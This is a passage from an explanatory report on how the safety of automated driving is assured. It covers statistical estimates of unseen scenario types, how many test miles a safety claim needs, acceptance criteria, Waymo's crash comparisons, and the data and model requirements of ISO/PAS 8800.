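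The figure for unseen scenarios also depends heavily on how finely people divide scenarios into types. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) studied this in *Blind-Spot Mass*, using data from wearable motion sensors. Sorting a public data set by activity alone gave 14 states. Adding the tilt of the sensor gave 44, and adding the intensity of movement gave 78. With a still finer division of the same data, states with fewer than five examples made up about 95% of expected use. A developer who wants a low figure can get one by using broad types.

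The risk can also be large even when the chance of meeting a new type of scenario is small. If a fleet meets 500,000 scenarios a day and 0.2% are of types missing from the database, it meets about 1,000 of these a day. The fleet would have one serious crash every ten days if one in 10,000 of them ended in one, and ten a day if one in 100 did. The Good–Turing figure is the same in both cases because it counts new types regardless of what happens in them. Pal and colleagues define a version that weights each state by its consequences, but someone must supply those weights, including for states that nobody has observed.

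### How many recordings would be enough?

In *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025) asked how many scenarios a database needs before its owners can be 95% confident that it includes every scenario type that occurs above a given frequency.

They also used highD, but used a neural network to form the categories. Each scenario was three seconds long and recorded the positions and speeds of up to nine vehicles. The network sorted 9,841 training scenarios into 64, 128 or 253 categories. The researchers then added an imaginary category with a chosen probability and drew scenarios at random until they had at least one from every category, including the imaginary one. They repeated this 100,000 times. The table gives the number of scenarios needed.

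| Probability of the missing type | 64 categories | 128 categories | 253 categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,853 | 29,986 | 35,773 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,544 | 35,549 | 39,144 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 296,881 | 301,999 | 296,292 |

A short calculation explains the bottom row. A type with probability p is absent from S independent scenarios with probability (1−p)^S, which falls to 5% when S is about 3/p. For p = 1 in 100,000, that is about 300,000 scenarios, regardless of the number of categories. The top row rises with the number of categories because some of the finer categories are rarer than 1 in 1,000, and the database must contain those too.

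By this standard, the 9,841 training scenarios are enough in only one of the nine cases, the one with 64 categories and a missing type with a frequency of 1 in 1,000. The numbers are approximate because the intended precision would have required trillions of repetitions. The researchers also balanced the data so that left lane changes, right lane changes and lane keeping were about equally common, which means the frequencies don't match real traffic. They also found no reliable way to choose the best number of categories. The result is most useful as a warning about scale, because each tenfold drop in the missing type's frequency eventually requires ten times as much data.

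Developers can get more recordings by pooling what they have. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes a common interface, built by the European research project SUNRISE, that lets users search separate scenario databases as if they were one. A related project, SYNERGIES, is developing measures of how representative the combined collection is. Representativeness matters because accident databases and ordinary-driving databases contain scenarios in very different proportions. Merging them helps developers find new types of scenario, but it violates the assumption behind the Good–Turing estimate.

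### When does a simulated test count?

Developers run most combinations in simulation because it is cheap and nobody gets hurt. Passing a simulated test is evidence about the real car only if the simulator reproduces the factors that determine the outcome.

Under ISO 34505, engineers compare the test that ran with the one they specified, since a simulated car, for example, may have cut in later than planned. They also evaluate whether the simulation was valid and how likely the resulting scenario is in reality. ISO 34502 has an informative annex on qualifying virtual test platforms.

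The most direct evidence that a simulator is accurate comes from running the same concrete scenarios in the simulator and on a track, then comparing results such as when the car detects an obstacle and where it stops. Agreement is evidence of accuracy only for the quantities compared and for similar conditions. A simulator that correctly predicts braking distances on dry asphalt may still be wrong about how low sun affects a camera.

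Learned components make this harder because people cannot judge by eye whether a simulated image is close enough to a real one. A rendered street can look real to an engineer but differ from a photograph in fine texture or sensor noise that affects the network. Patel and colleagues note that learned systems may behave inconsistently on similar inputs. The comparison should therefore test whether the network makes the same errors in matched real and simulated scenes, such as missing the same pedestrians.

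The same difficulty undermines coverage measures. Counting one test as covering a whole group assumes that the system treats all members of the group alike. Engineers can often check this by reading hand-written code, but not by reading a trained network. Phil Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, writes in the essay *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* that his team found an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included neither rain nor construction zones. A person would put pedestrians in yellow and grey coats in the same group, so a test with a grey coat would have counted as covering both.

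Conversely, scenes with the same contents can require different behaviour. Koopman compares a pedestrian resting a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign with a construction worker holding a portable one. Both scenes contain a person, a pole and a stop sign. The car should stop at the fixed sign and continue when the way is clear, but at the portable sign it must wait until the worker turns the sign.

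### The heavy tail

Koopman has also made the strongest argument against relying on testing to find hazards. It concerns a *heavy tail*, which is a very large number of extremely rare hazards that together make up much of the risk. In slides for a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) compared two imaginary worlds in which a car meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles on average.

In two hypothetical worlds, test vehicles meet a surprise once every million miles on average. In the first, there are 100 kinds of surprise, and each occurs once every 100 million miles. After a billion miles of testing, the developers have seen each kind about ten times and, with luck, fixed them all. In the second, there are 100,000 kinds, and each occurs once every 100 billion miles. A billion miles of testing reveals only about 1% of them, and fixing all of those raises the average distance between surprises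 to just 1.01 million miles.

Before the fixes, the two cars are equally dangerous, and both produce about 1,000 surprises during the test. Developers can tell them apart by applying Good–Turing estimation to the surprises alone. In the world with 100 kinds of surprise, almost no kind occurs just once, so the next surprise will almost certainly be familiar. In the world with 100,000 kinds, about 99% of the surprises are the only ones of their kind, so the next has about a 99% chance of being new. A team whose recorded surprises are nearly all different therefore has good reason to expect that fixing them one by one will achieve little.

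More efficient testing helps to some extent. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* gives the example of one car following another. Nearly every combination of speed and distance is harmless, so most random tests reveal nothing. Engineers can test the dangerous combinations more often and then adjust the results to compensate. In the simplest version, if hard braking at a short gap is 1,000 times as common in the tests as on the road, each resulting crash counts as one-thousandth of a crash. *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, by Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, presents a more advanced method for such rare events. Both methods still cover only crashes that the simulator can produce.

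A better reply is that a car can handle a hazard safely even if nobody listed it, provided that the hazard does not defeat all its defences at once. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, describe how BMW applied this idea to a system that drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. In their simplified example, a camera, a lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and a radar each look for pedestrians, and the car brakes if at least two of them detect one. In 1,000 encounters the three sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians. Allowing for the small sample, the estimated failure probabilities are 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. If the sensors fail independently, the probability that at least two miss the same pedestrian is

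p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 0.000011

To support the same figure by testing the whole car without looking inside it, engineers would need about 100,000 successful stops, or 100 times as much data. As with error injection, they do not need to know why a sensor might fail.

The argument depends on the sensors failing independently, which Werling and colleagues assume only for a first analysis. Suppose that heavy spray makes two sensors miss the same pedestrian in one encounter out of 10,000. This alone gives a failure probability of 0.0001, about nine times the original estimate, and a sample of 1,000 encounters has roughly a 90% chance of containing no such case. Developers therefore still have to search for conditions that affect several sensors together. This search is much smaller than one for every possible surprise, but if these conditions have a heavy tail, it could still miss some.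 Redundant sensors also do little to help with the portable stop sign, because all of them may detect it correctly and the planning software may still choose the wrong response.

For those cases, robotaxi companies use remote assistants, people the car can contact for help. Koopman considers them essential for general robotaxi service with current technology, but points out that the car has to detect that it needs help, and that learned systems tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations. Koopman thinks developers will never find every rare case, and that what matters is whether they can find enough for people to accept the remaining risk.

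## How much remaining risk is acceptable, and what can testing prove?

Since developers will never find every rare hazard, someone has to decide how much risk may remain when a vehicle goes on sale. An *acceptance criterion* defines the level of risk that counts as reasonable. According to ISO, it can be a number, such as a maximum accident rate per kilometre, or a comparison. For example, developers might compare a lane-keeping assistant's unintended steering with a gust of side wind, which drivers already know how to correct.

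### Four ways to set the limit

ISO's definition names one principle, *as low as reasonably practicable* (ALARP), which comes from British safety law. Developers must keep reducing a risk until the next measure would cost grossly more than the harm it would prevent. They have to justify stopping even if their product is already safer than its rivals. The result depends heavily on who does the calculation and what value they put on an injury, because the manufacturer saves money by leaving out an extra sensor while passengers and bystanders bear the risk.

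Railway engineers use two other rules. One, which originated in France, requires a new system to be at least as good overall as the one it replaces. Under this rule, a new tram can be more dangerous at level crossings if it is sufficiently safer elsewhere, in which case people at the crossings bear added risk for the benefit of passengers.

The other rule, *minimum endogenous mortality*, limits the risk to each individual. It starts from the lowest death rate of any age group, that of children between about 5 and 15, which railway engineers put at 2 in 10,000 a year. A new technical system must not noticeably raise that rate, and in practice engineers allow it to add at most 1 in 100,000 a year. The rule does not limit total deaths, so a system that exposed all of the roughly 340 million people in the United States to the maximum risk could meet it while killing 3,400 of them a year.

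For automated driving, a common choice is a *positive risk balance*, which means that using the system reduces risk on average compared with human driving. Werling and colleagues, who described BMW's safety framework, write it as

k·λ(system) < λ(human)

Here λ is the average number of injuries per hour and k is a safety factor greater than 1. The inequality must hold separately for injuries that are light or worse, severe or worse, and fatal. In their invented example, a billion hours of human driving lead to 140 severe injuries and 10 deaths, a combined rate of 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. With k = 2, the system would have to average less than one severe or fatal injury per roughly 13 million hours.

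Because the rule applies at every level of severity, developers can't offset extra deaths by preventing bruises. They can still shift harm from one group to another. Suppose that over some distance human drivers kill 80 car occupants and 20 pedestrians, and automated cars kill 30 of each. Total deaths fall by 40%, but pedestrian deaths rise by half, and the pedestrians never chose to use the system. Applying the rule to each group separately would prevent this, though developers would need enough data on each group. Even if deaths fall in every group, automated cars will kill some people who would have survived with a human driver.

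The criterion also depends on which human drivers the system is compared with. Werling and colleagues point out that restricting a system's operational design domain can make the criterion stricter, because human drivers may also have fewer accidents within that domain. Some lawmakers prefer the benchmark of a competent and careful driver, partly because the average includes drunk and exhausted drivers.

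### From a criterion to a test

An acceptance criterion usually concerns harm, and developers cannot let test cars injure people to find out whether they meet it. So they need a *validation target*, a value they can reach in testing to support the claim that they meet the criterion. ISO's examples include an endurance run of a set number of hours without hazardous behaviour. One criterion may need several targets, which depend on the market and the scenarios in which people will use the function.

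Take needless hard braking. For hazards that can arise at any moment of a continuing situation, Werling and colleagues calculate the rate of injury as

λ(injury) = p(s)·λ(b)·p(c)·p(i)

Here p(s) is the share of driving time spent in the dangerous situation, in this case with another car close behind. λ(b) is how many times per hour the system brakes needlessly in that situation, p(c) is the probability that a collision follows, and p(i) is the probability that the collision injures someone.

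Suppose these shares are 10% for p(s), 2% for p(c) and 10% for p(i), and the developers allow this hazard one injury per 100 million hours. Then λ(b) may be at most 10⁻⁸/(0.1·0.02·0.1) = 5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, or one needless braking event in 20,000 hours. A test fleet can look for events at that rate, but the developers still have to work out how many hours without one would be convincing.

### What a clean record proves

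The arithmetic is the same as for a rare scenario type missing from a database. If an event has a constant rate r per mile and what happens in one mile does not affect the next, the probability of driving n miles without it is very nearly e^(−rn). The 95% upper limit on r is the rate at which such a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

e^(−rn) = 0.05, so r = ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n

The braking target therefore requires about 3 × 20,000 = 60,000 hours without needless braking, assuming a car behind does not affect how often the system brakes. The bound applies equally to miles, hours, parking manoeuvres and an AI agent's tasks.

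*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied this reasoning to road deaths. The US had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013, so an automated fleet would have to drive 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million, miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

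Even this distance is optimistic, because it assumes no deaths. A fleet exactly as safe as the average driver would have three deaths on average over that distance, and one twice as safe would have 1.5. The safer fleet would have at least one death, and so fail the test, about 78% of the time. If it had one death, it would need about 435 million miles in total to support the same claim. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same hundred cars.

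The result also depends on the confidence level and on whether deaths or injuries are counted. At 50% confidence, which the car industry sometimes uses for components, 64 million miles without a death would be enough. Reported injuries are far more common than deaths, at 77 per 100 million miles, so about 4 million injury-free miles would be enough at 95% confidence. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not show that cars were safe, in terms of deaths and injuries, before they went on sale.

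### Getting by with fewer miles

Engineers can reduce the mileage by adding other knowledge, but each way of doing so depends on an assumption that they must support separately.

Splitting the risk into factors saves the most testing in the braking example. To show directly that needless braking causes no more than one injury in 100 million hours, the fleet would need 300 million hours without such an injury, 5,000 times the 60,000 hours above. The method works only if the other factors are accurate and apply under the conditions in which the failure occurs.

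Rain can easily break that condition. Suppose roads are wet 10% of the time. The system brakes too late in 1% of encounters with an obstacle on wet roads and 0.1% on dry ones, and late braking causes a collision 50% of the time on wet roads and 10% on dry ones. Multiplying the all-weather averages of these two rates gives a collision probability of about 0.027% per encounter. Calculating wet and dry roads separately gives 0.059%, more than twice as much. Werling and colleagues recommend cautious estimates or smaller sub-scenarios when several factors share a cause.

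Engineers can also count a more frequent event instead of a rare one, such as airbag deployments instead of deaths. This assumes that the ratio between the two is about the same for automated cars as for human drivers. If automated cars have few ordinary crashes but a larger share of their crashes are fatal, counting airbag deployments will make them look safer than they are. In BMW's example, redundancy across three sensors reduced the data requirement a hundredfold, but this approach requires either that the sensors fail independently or that engineers have a good estimate of how often they fail together.

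*Conservative Bayesian inference* uses what engineers knew before the road test. Ordinary Bayesian methods begin with a probability for every possible failure rate and update these probabilities as results come in. Few engineers can justify all of these starting probabilities, but design analysis and simulation may justify a single statement, such as "we are 90% sure that the death rate is at most a tenth of the human rate". The conservative method uses the least favourable set of starting probabilities that agrees with this statement.

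Let p be the rate the car must not exceed, ε the lower rate in the engineers' statement and θ their confidence in it. The least favourable case puts probability θ exactly at ε and the rest just above p. A car there is too dangerous, but only barely, so it is the unsafe car most likely to produce a clean record. After n miles without a death, confidence that the rate is at most p is therefore at least

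θe^(−εn) / (θe^(−εn) + (1−θ)e^(−pn))

If p is the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, ε is a tenth of that and θ is 90%, confidence reaches 95% after about 76 million miles instead of 275 million. If θ is 50%, it takes about 300 million miles, so weak prior evidence does not reduce the testing needed. The prior evidence has to be separate from the test miles, or the engineers will count the same miles twice. The car industry's standards writers already know of this idea. ISO's bibliography for ISO 21448 lists a 1997 paper by Littlewood and Wright on conservative rules for deciding when to stop testing safety-critical software.

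### BMW's calculation for a whole vehicle

Werling and colleagues combined several of these methods in the framework BMW used to develop its motorway traffic-jam system and get it approved. The system is at Level 3 of the industry's automation scale, so the driver may stop watching the road but must take over when asked. The alternative is to build a car first and then measure its failure rate on the road, which Werling and colleagues call the "approval trap" because the measurement would take a large fleet many years.

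Their main complaint is that existing standards rely on a step that nobody has explained. For Level 3 and above, ISO 21448 suggests breaking down a numerical criterion for the whole vehicle into performance that engineers can check in each component, but it is vague about how. ISO/PAS 8800 then assumes that developers have already done this and assigned target error rates to the AI component. So a team could train a pedestrian detector to meet a target that nobody had properly derived from an acceptable number of injuries.

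The gap is less serious when a driver supervises the system. In one of their examples, a lane-keeping assistant is allowed to fail once every 1,000 hours because the driver can usually correct it. By the bound above, about 3,000 hours without a failure would support the claim that it meets this target. A Level 3 system can't rely on the driver in this way, so its sensors and software must meet much stricter targets.

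Under BMW's framework, engineers list the hazardous behaviours of the whole vehicle and estimate the risk from each. For short-lived situations, such as another car cutting in, they first assume that the system fails every time. If the resulting risk is only a small part of what the acceptance criterion allows, they accept it. Otherwise, they restrict the product, for example by not allowing it to operate in rain, or write a safety requirement and design the system to meet it.

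They then measure how sensor errors vary with the surroundings and simulate many randomly chosen scenarios and errors. They add up the injury rates across all hazard scenarios and compare the total with the criterion. If the total is too high, a sensitivity analysis shows whether to improve a component or collect more data to narrow an uncertain estimate. After release, BMW monitors the system and can switch it off on particular stretches of road.

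This is a usable way to supply the missing step, and it has held up under a regulator's scrutiny. However, outsiders cannot check the resulting risk estimate, because the published examples use simplified numbers. The estimate also covers only the hazards that somebody listed, and Werling and colleagues know of no method that guarantees a complete list.

### What Waymo's miles show about injuries

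Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has now driven a distance that looked out of reach in 2016. By the end of June 2026, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo publishes these comparisons, in crashes per million miles:

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
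| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The human benchmark covers passenger vehicles on surface streets in the areas where Waymo operates. It excludes freeways and gives more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. It includes all human drivers, even impaired and distracted ones, so it compares Waymo with current traffic rather than with a careful driver. Waymo counts its crashes regardless of who was at fault.

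Waymo also adjusts the human injury rate upward because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74%, instead of 82%. The benchmark does not account for the time of day, although crash rates are generally higher late at night.

Waymo had 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 86% fewer that injured cyclists and 82% fewer that injured motorcyclists, so the average reduction does not seem to come at the expense of people outside the car. But the benefit varies by place and type of crash. Injury crashes were 90% less frequent in San Francisco and 65% less frequent in Los Angeles. The reduction was 96% for crashes between vehicles at intersections and 48% for front-to-rear crashes.

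The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by American insurers, has independently checked Waymo's record. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) used crash reports to the federal government from 2021 to 2024 and counted only the crashes that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. Driverless Waymo cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same places. Injury crashes were 81% less frequent, almost exactly Waymo's own figure. Compared with human drivers, Waymo had 35% fewer reportable crashes in San Francisco but 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

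The abstract of the same study, *Rise of the machines*, also reports that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, and were rear-ended 40% less often. The second figure is useful because a car that brakes needlessly could avoid hitting others but cause them to hit it. IIHS still relied on Waymo for the mileage, which companies are not required to report. Waymo's competitors do not publish their mileage, so nobody can calculate comparable rates for them.

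*We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) collects objections from researchers. Henry Liu of the University of Michigan said it was unfair to compare Waymo's cars with human driving in general because they had mostly driven on streets with speed limits of 35 miles per hour or less. Waymo's surface-street benchmark largely meets that objection, but the results can't be extended to freeways. Koopman noted that Waymo's cars carry no passengers for about half of their mileage in California, which leaves fewer people in the car to injure. That could lower the injury rate, but it cannot explain the equally large drop in airbag deployments, since Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside.

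The objection about remote assistants is harder to dismiss, because outsiders do not know how often they help Waymo's cars. The crash rates therefore describe the cars and assistants together, and might not hold if Waymo expanded its fleet faster than its remote support. Even so, there is strong evidence that this combination has been safer than current human driving, as measured by injuries on the city streets where Waymo operates.

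### What they show about deaths

There is much less evidence on deaths. Waymo's 271.3 million miles are almost the distance Kalra and Paddock calculated, but their figure applies only if there are no deaths. By January 2026, when the published total was about 127 million miles, Waymo's cars had been involved in two fatal crashes, although the cars were not directly responsible for either.

Matthew Raifman of the University of California, Berkeley, told Zipper that dividing total miles by total deaths would give Waymo a worse record than human drivers. Waymo has had two fatal crashes in 127 million miles, or about one per 64 million, while human drivers average about 80 million miles per death. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers*, whose author discloses that a spouse works at Google, replied that this compares how often Waymo's cars are in fatal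 crashes with how often people die per mile driven by all cars. If two cars each drive 100,000 miles and then collide, killing one person, there has been one death in 200,000 miles of driving, but each car has been in a fatal crash after 100,000 miles.

The Argument calculates that human drivers are involved in a fatal crash about once every 56 million miles, slightly more often than Waymo. Koopman instead divides each death equally among the vehicles in the crash. This assigns Waymo 0.33 of a death from a three-vehicle crash and 0.14 from a seven-vehicle crash, a total of 0.47 deaths in 127 million miles. Waymo's rate is lower than the human rate of one death per 80 million miles, with which it can be compared directly.

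Two crashes are too few to decide the question under either method, although The Argument's arithmetic is right. Even if there had been no deaths in 127 million miles, the 95% upper limit on the death rate would have been about 2.4 per 100 million miles, nearly twice the human rate. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to test deaths separately. Koopman estimates that a clear comparison will take about 2 billion miles.

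The Argument infers that Waymo probably prevents deaths because crashes with airbag deployments or serious injuries are much rarer than with human drivers. That seems likely, but it depends on how often those crashes are fatal. Liu thinks robotaxi crashes could be deadlier than similar crashes in human-driven cars because fewer passengers will wear seat belts. But Waymo requires seat belts, and most of the people endangered by cars on city streets are outside the car. A more serious possibility is a software error, shared by every car in the fleet, that rarely matters but is fatal when it does. Past airbag data might not reveal it.

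### Why software updates weaken old evidence

All these calculations assume that the miles come from the same system. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 mailing-list message, Strigini defended Kalra and Paddock's argument and made explicit that it assumes neither the system nor the way people use it changes. Waymo updates its software frequently, so its early miles are evidence about software it no longer runs. Koopman suggested that companies "reset the odometer" after major updates.

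Waymo pools the miles from all its software versions. It defends this by saying that splitting the data would weaken the statistics, that recent miles dominate the total because the fleet has grown, and that it evaluates each new version before release. Its results have also been stable. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an 80% reduction in injury crashes in Waymo's first 7.1 million driverless miles, close to the current 82%. This suggests that Waymo's development process has so far produced consistently safe versions, but it is weaker evidence that the next version will be safe. In December 2025, for instance, Waymo recalled software because its cars were driving past stopped school buses, and Missy Cummings of George Mason University suggested that a faulty update might be the cause.

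How much a reset would matter depends on the outcome being measured. If a fleet drove 4 million miles a week and got a major update every ten weeks, each version would cover 40 million miles. Human drivers at Waymo's benchmark rate would have about 150 injury crashes in that distance, and Waymo at its present rate would have about 27. That is more than enough data to detect the difference, and a large deterioration would show within weeks. For deaths, even 40 million miles without one would only give an upper limit of 7.5 per 100 million miles, about six times the human rate, so no version would stay on the road long enough to build up its own evidence.

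Developers can reuse some evidence from the old version if they show that the update is unlikely to have made the car more dangerous, for example by rerunning earlier tests and comparing the two versions in simulation. But if engineers are only 90% sure that the new version is no worse, a cautious assessor cannot draw more than about 90% confidence in it from miles driven by the old version, even billions of them.

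## What does ISO/PAS 8800 ask of the learned model and its data?

When developers retrain a network, miles driven with the old version are weaker evidence for the new one, so the developers need other reasons to trust it. Under ISO/PAS 8800, those reasons come from the requirements on the model, its training data, tests of the model itself, and the argument that connects all three.

### How it extends the older standards

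Developers use ISO/PAS 8800 alongside ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. According to ISO's preview of the published text, the specification adapts ISO 26262 for malfunctions of an AI system and extends ISO 21448 for functional insufficiencies. It also covers AI that falls outside ISO 21448, such as an engine controller that uses AI to improve its performance.

Parts of the same component can fall under different standards. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) explains that a trained network comes under ISO/PAS 8800, but a conventional program that prepares the network's input stays under ISO 26262. According to a training slide deck by Jama Software (2025), ISO/PAS 8800 defines AI safety as the absence of unreasonable risk due to AI errors caused by faults and functional insufficiencies. That is much narrower than the term's usual meaning in debates about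 frontier AI.

ISO/PAS 8800 leaves hazard analysis to the older standards. If the vehicle-level analysis overlooks a hazard, the model gets no requirement to prevent it. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from hands-off driving, in which a car's software mistakes an ordinary road for the motorway next to it and offers to steer. Under ISO 26262, this hazard received no integrity level because the driver remains responsible, but under ISO 21448 the team still had to assess the remaining risk. A company that looked only at the ISO 26262 result might never apply ISO/PAS 8800 to the network that caused the mistake.

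ISO also concedes that, because AI has so many uses and changes so quickly, "it is not possible to provide detailed requirements" that would achieve an acceptably low residual risk. Developers must instead build an assurance argument, the reasoning at the centre of a safety case, for each project. Following the document therefore does not prove that a product is safe, and much depends on how critically someone reviews the argument. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) had already criticised the safety community for describing such arguments without detailed criteria for the evidence in them. More worked examples may help, and work on a technical report began in June 2026, according to *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*, a project page from the German standards body DIN.

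### From missed stop signs to a score for the network

The life cycle starts with safety requirements that the vehicle team assigns to the AI system. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, follows one example through most of the stages: a network that finds road signs in camera images. The vehicle team first decides how many stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles. From this, and from the car's speed and braking distance, it derives three requirements:

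- The network must detect a stop sign in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres.
- Where there is no stop sign, it must report none in at least 99% of frames.
- It must place the sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

These two limits are safe only with a further claim about how errors cluster over time, which Czarnecki and Kuwajima found was also missing from ISO 21448. At 50 km/h and 30 frames a second, a car records about 170 frames over the last 80 metres. Missing eight or nine of them does no harm if they are scattered. But a network that detects 19 signs in every frame and never detects the twentieth also reaches 95%, and a car using it could drive past one stop sign in 20. The second requirement permits 18 false detections a minute, so the car must not brake because of a single frame.

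Developers then translate the requirements into a measure they can use in training. Hawkins uses *mean average precision*, a score from 0 to 1 that combines how many signs the network finds, how many of its detections are correct and how well its boxes fit the signs. The network must score at least 0.90. Because the score merges three kinds of error, a low number of false alarms could offset missed signs, so developers must show that a score of 0.90 satisfies all three original requirements.

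The developers also refine the *input space*, the range of inputs the model has to handle. It covers conditions in the world, such as rain, fog and damaged signs, and properties of the data, such as image size and resolution. If the model meets its requirements in only part of this space, they must report the limitation to the vehicle team, which can add a sensor or restrict where the car operates.

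In the design stage, developers must justify that their chosen type of AI can meet the requirements, and they must limit the effect of the errors that remain. In the sign example, a conventional program rejects images that are too dark or noisy, and a rejection can put the car into a safe state. The developers train many candidate networks and choose one by weighing missed signs against false detections. Developers must also examine how the computers used for training differ from the one in the car.

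### How missing data becomes a cause of hazard

Developers following ISO/PAS 8800 also apply safety analysis to the data, because an image that nobody collected may cause a defect in a learned component, much as a faulty line of code can in an ordinary program.

*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) describes the dataset life cycle, which has the same V shape as the software life cycle. Developers write requirements for the data, design the dataset, then collect and label it. They carry out safety analyses during these three stages. They then verify that the dataset meets the requirements, validate that it suits its purpose, and maintain it while the product is in use.

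For the camera that missed a person in a wheelchair, such an analysis might start with guidewords like "no", "less" and "wrong". The guideword "no" might lead to "no wheelchair users at dusk", a gap in the data. The network may then not learn to recognise such a person, and the car may not brake. Engineers can also work backwards from the collision to the missing images. Either way, they write a data requirement to close the gap, such as a minimum number of images of wheelchair users at dusk, some partly hidden by parked vehicles. They must be able to trace this data requirement to the safety requirement it supports.

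ISO/PAS 8800 lists nine properties that developers can use to find such gaps. Abbaspour and colleagues checked how well the publications for three widely used driving data sets (KITTI, nuScenes and the Waymo Open Dataset) document these properties.

| Property | Meaning | Evidence in the publications |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Labels contain few errors | Partial for all three |
| Completeness | The data cover the input space and dangerous cases | Partial for all three |
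| Correctness | The data match the real things they represent | Explicit for all three |
| Independence | Test data do not overlap with training data | Partial for KITTI, none for the others |
| Integrity | Storage and processing have not corrupted the data | Explicit for all three |
| Representativeness | The mix of cases fits the intended use | Partial for all three |
| Temporality | The data are not out of date | None for KITTI, partial for the others |
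| Traceability | Others can reconstruct where the data came from and how developers used them | Explicit for all three |
| Verifiability | Others can check the data objectively | Explicit for all three |

The pattern fits the purpose of these data sets, which researchers built to compare algorithms. That requires clean and reproducible data, but not proof that the data match the roads a particular car will drive on. A carmaker therefore cannot download one of these data sets and assume it meets the data requirements.

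Developers can easily violate the independence of training and test data by accident. If they split neighbouring video frames between the two sets, the network is tested on images nearly identical to those it was trained on. One study that Abbaspour and colleagues reviewed found that mapping data sets contained the same places in their training and test data. When the researchers separated the data by location, measured performance dropped significantly.

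Verification can be quite mechanical. In one example from Abbaspour and colleagues, the data set must contain at least 10,000 images, all labelled. A set of 11,000 images with only 9,500 labelled fails, which reveals that the labelling process skipped 1,500 images. Another requirement is that at most 70% of a labelled pedestrian may be hidden, so an image with 70.1% hidden fails. Such checks are useful, but they don't establish whether the limits are right. Abbaspour and colleagues give no calculation to show that 10,000 images would be enough, and a network trained under the second rule never learns from a pedestrian who is 80% hidden. The vehicle team would have to handle that case some other way.

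Hawkins's example shows how quickly the data needed for completeness grows. The developers have about 52,000 images of 43 classes of sign. They list four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign, and they require every viable combination. That is up to 4³·3³ = 1,728 combinations, or 74,304 if every class of sign needs each one, more than the number of images. Some combinations are impossible, but the developers still find too few images with heavy rain and add artificial ones. They then have to check that a network trained on artificial rain also works in real rain.

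The images also come from Germany, although the car is meant for British roads. The developers remove signs that Britain does not use, but this does not add any missing British signs. To balance the classes, they merge rare wildlife warnings into one class. This solves the shortage, but the network no longer tells the warnings apart, so the developers must confirm that the car does not need to.

Maintenance continues after release because streets, vehicles and clothing change. Developers can compare new inputs with the training data, watch for drops in the model's confidence scores, and later label a sample of the inputs to measure the model's actual errors. When they find a new gap, they revise the data requirements and repeat the affected steps. They must also approve a changed model again before releasing it.

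### Tests, failure analysis and tools

Developers must test AI components separately where possible, then test the integrated AI system, and then confirm that it meets its safety requirements inside the vehicle. Every component test needs a pass/fail criterion. For choosing test cases, ISO/PAS 8800 refers to methods in ISO 26262, such as testing one member of each group of similar inputs. When testing a network, developers could wrongly group the yellow and grey coats in Koopman's example together, so they need to supplement these methods with broader statistical tests.

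In Hawkins's example, people who did not develop the model assemble the verification data. They add difficult combinations, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and poor light. The chosen network keeps its score of 0.90 until the artificial haze in the images reaches a strength of 0.5. Because this limit is measured in artificial haze, someone still has to establish how thick the equivalent real fog would be, and then decide whether the car may drive in it.

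If a test fails, engineers must use safety analysis to find the cause. It may lie in the requirement, the data or the model's design, and each needs a different remedy. Engineers can use established methods for this analysis, including STPA and fault trees.

The last part of the life cycle concerns confidence in tools. A bug in a training library or labelling program can affect every model built with it, and inspecting the finished network may not reveal the bug. Developers need grounds for trusting both their training frameworks and the tools they use to manage the work. But ISO's scope text offers no specific guidelines for tools that use AI. This omission is awkward because developers now use AI models to label much of their driving data.

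### Combining measurements with judgement

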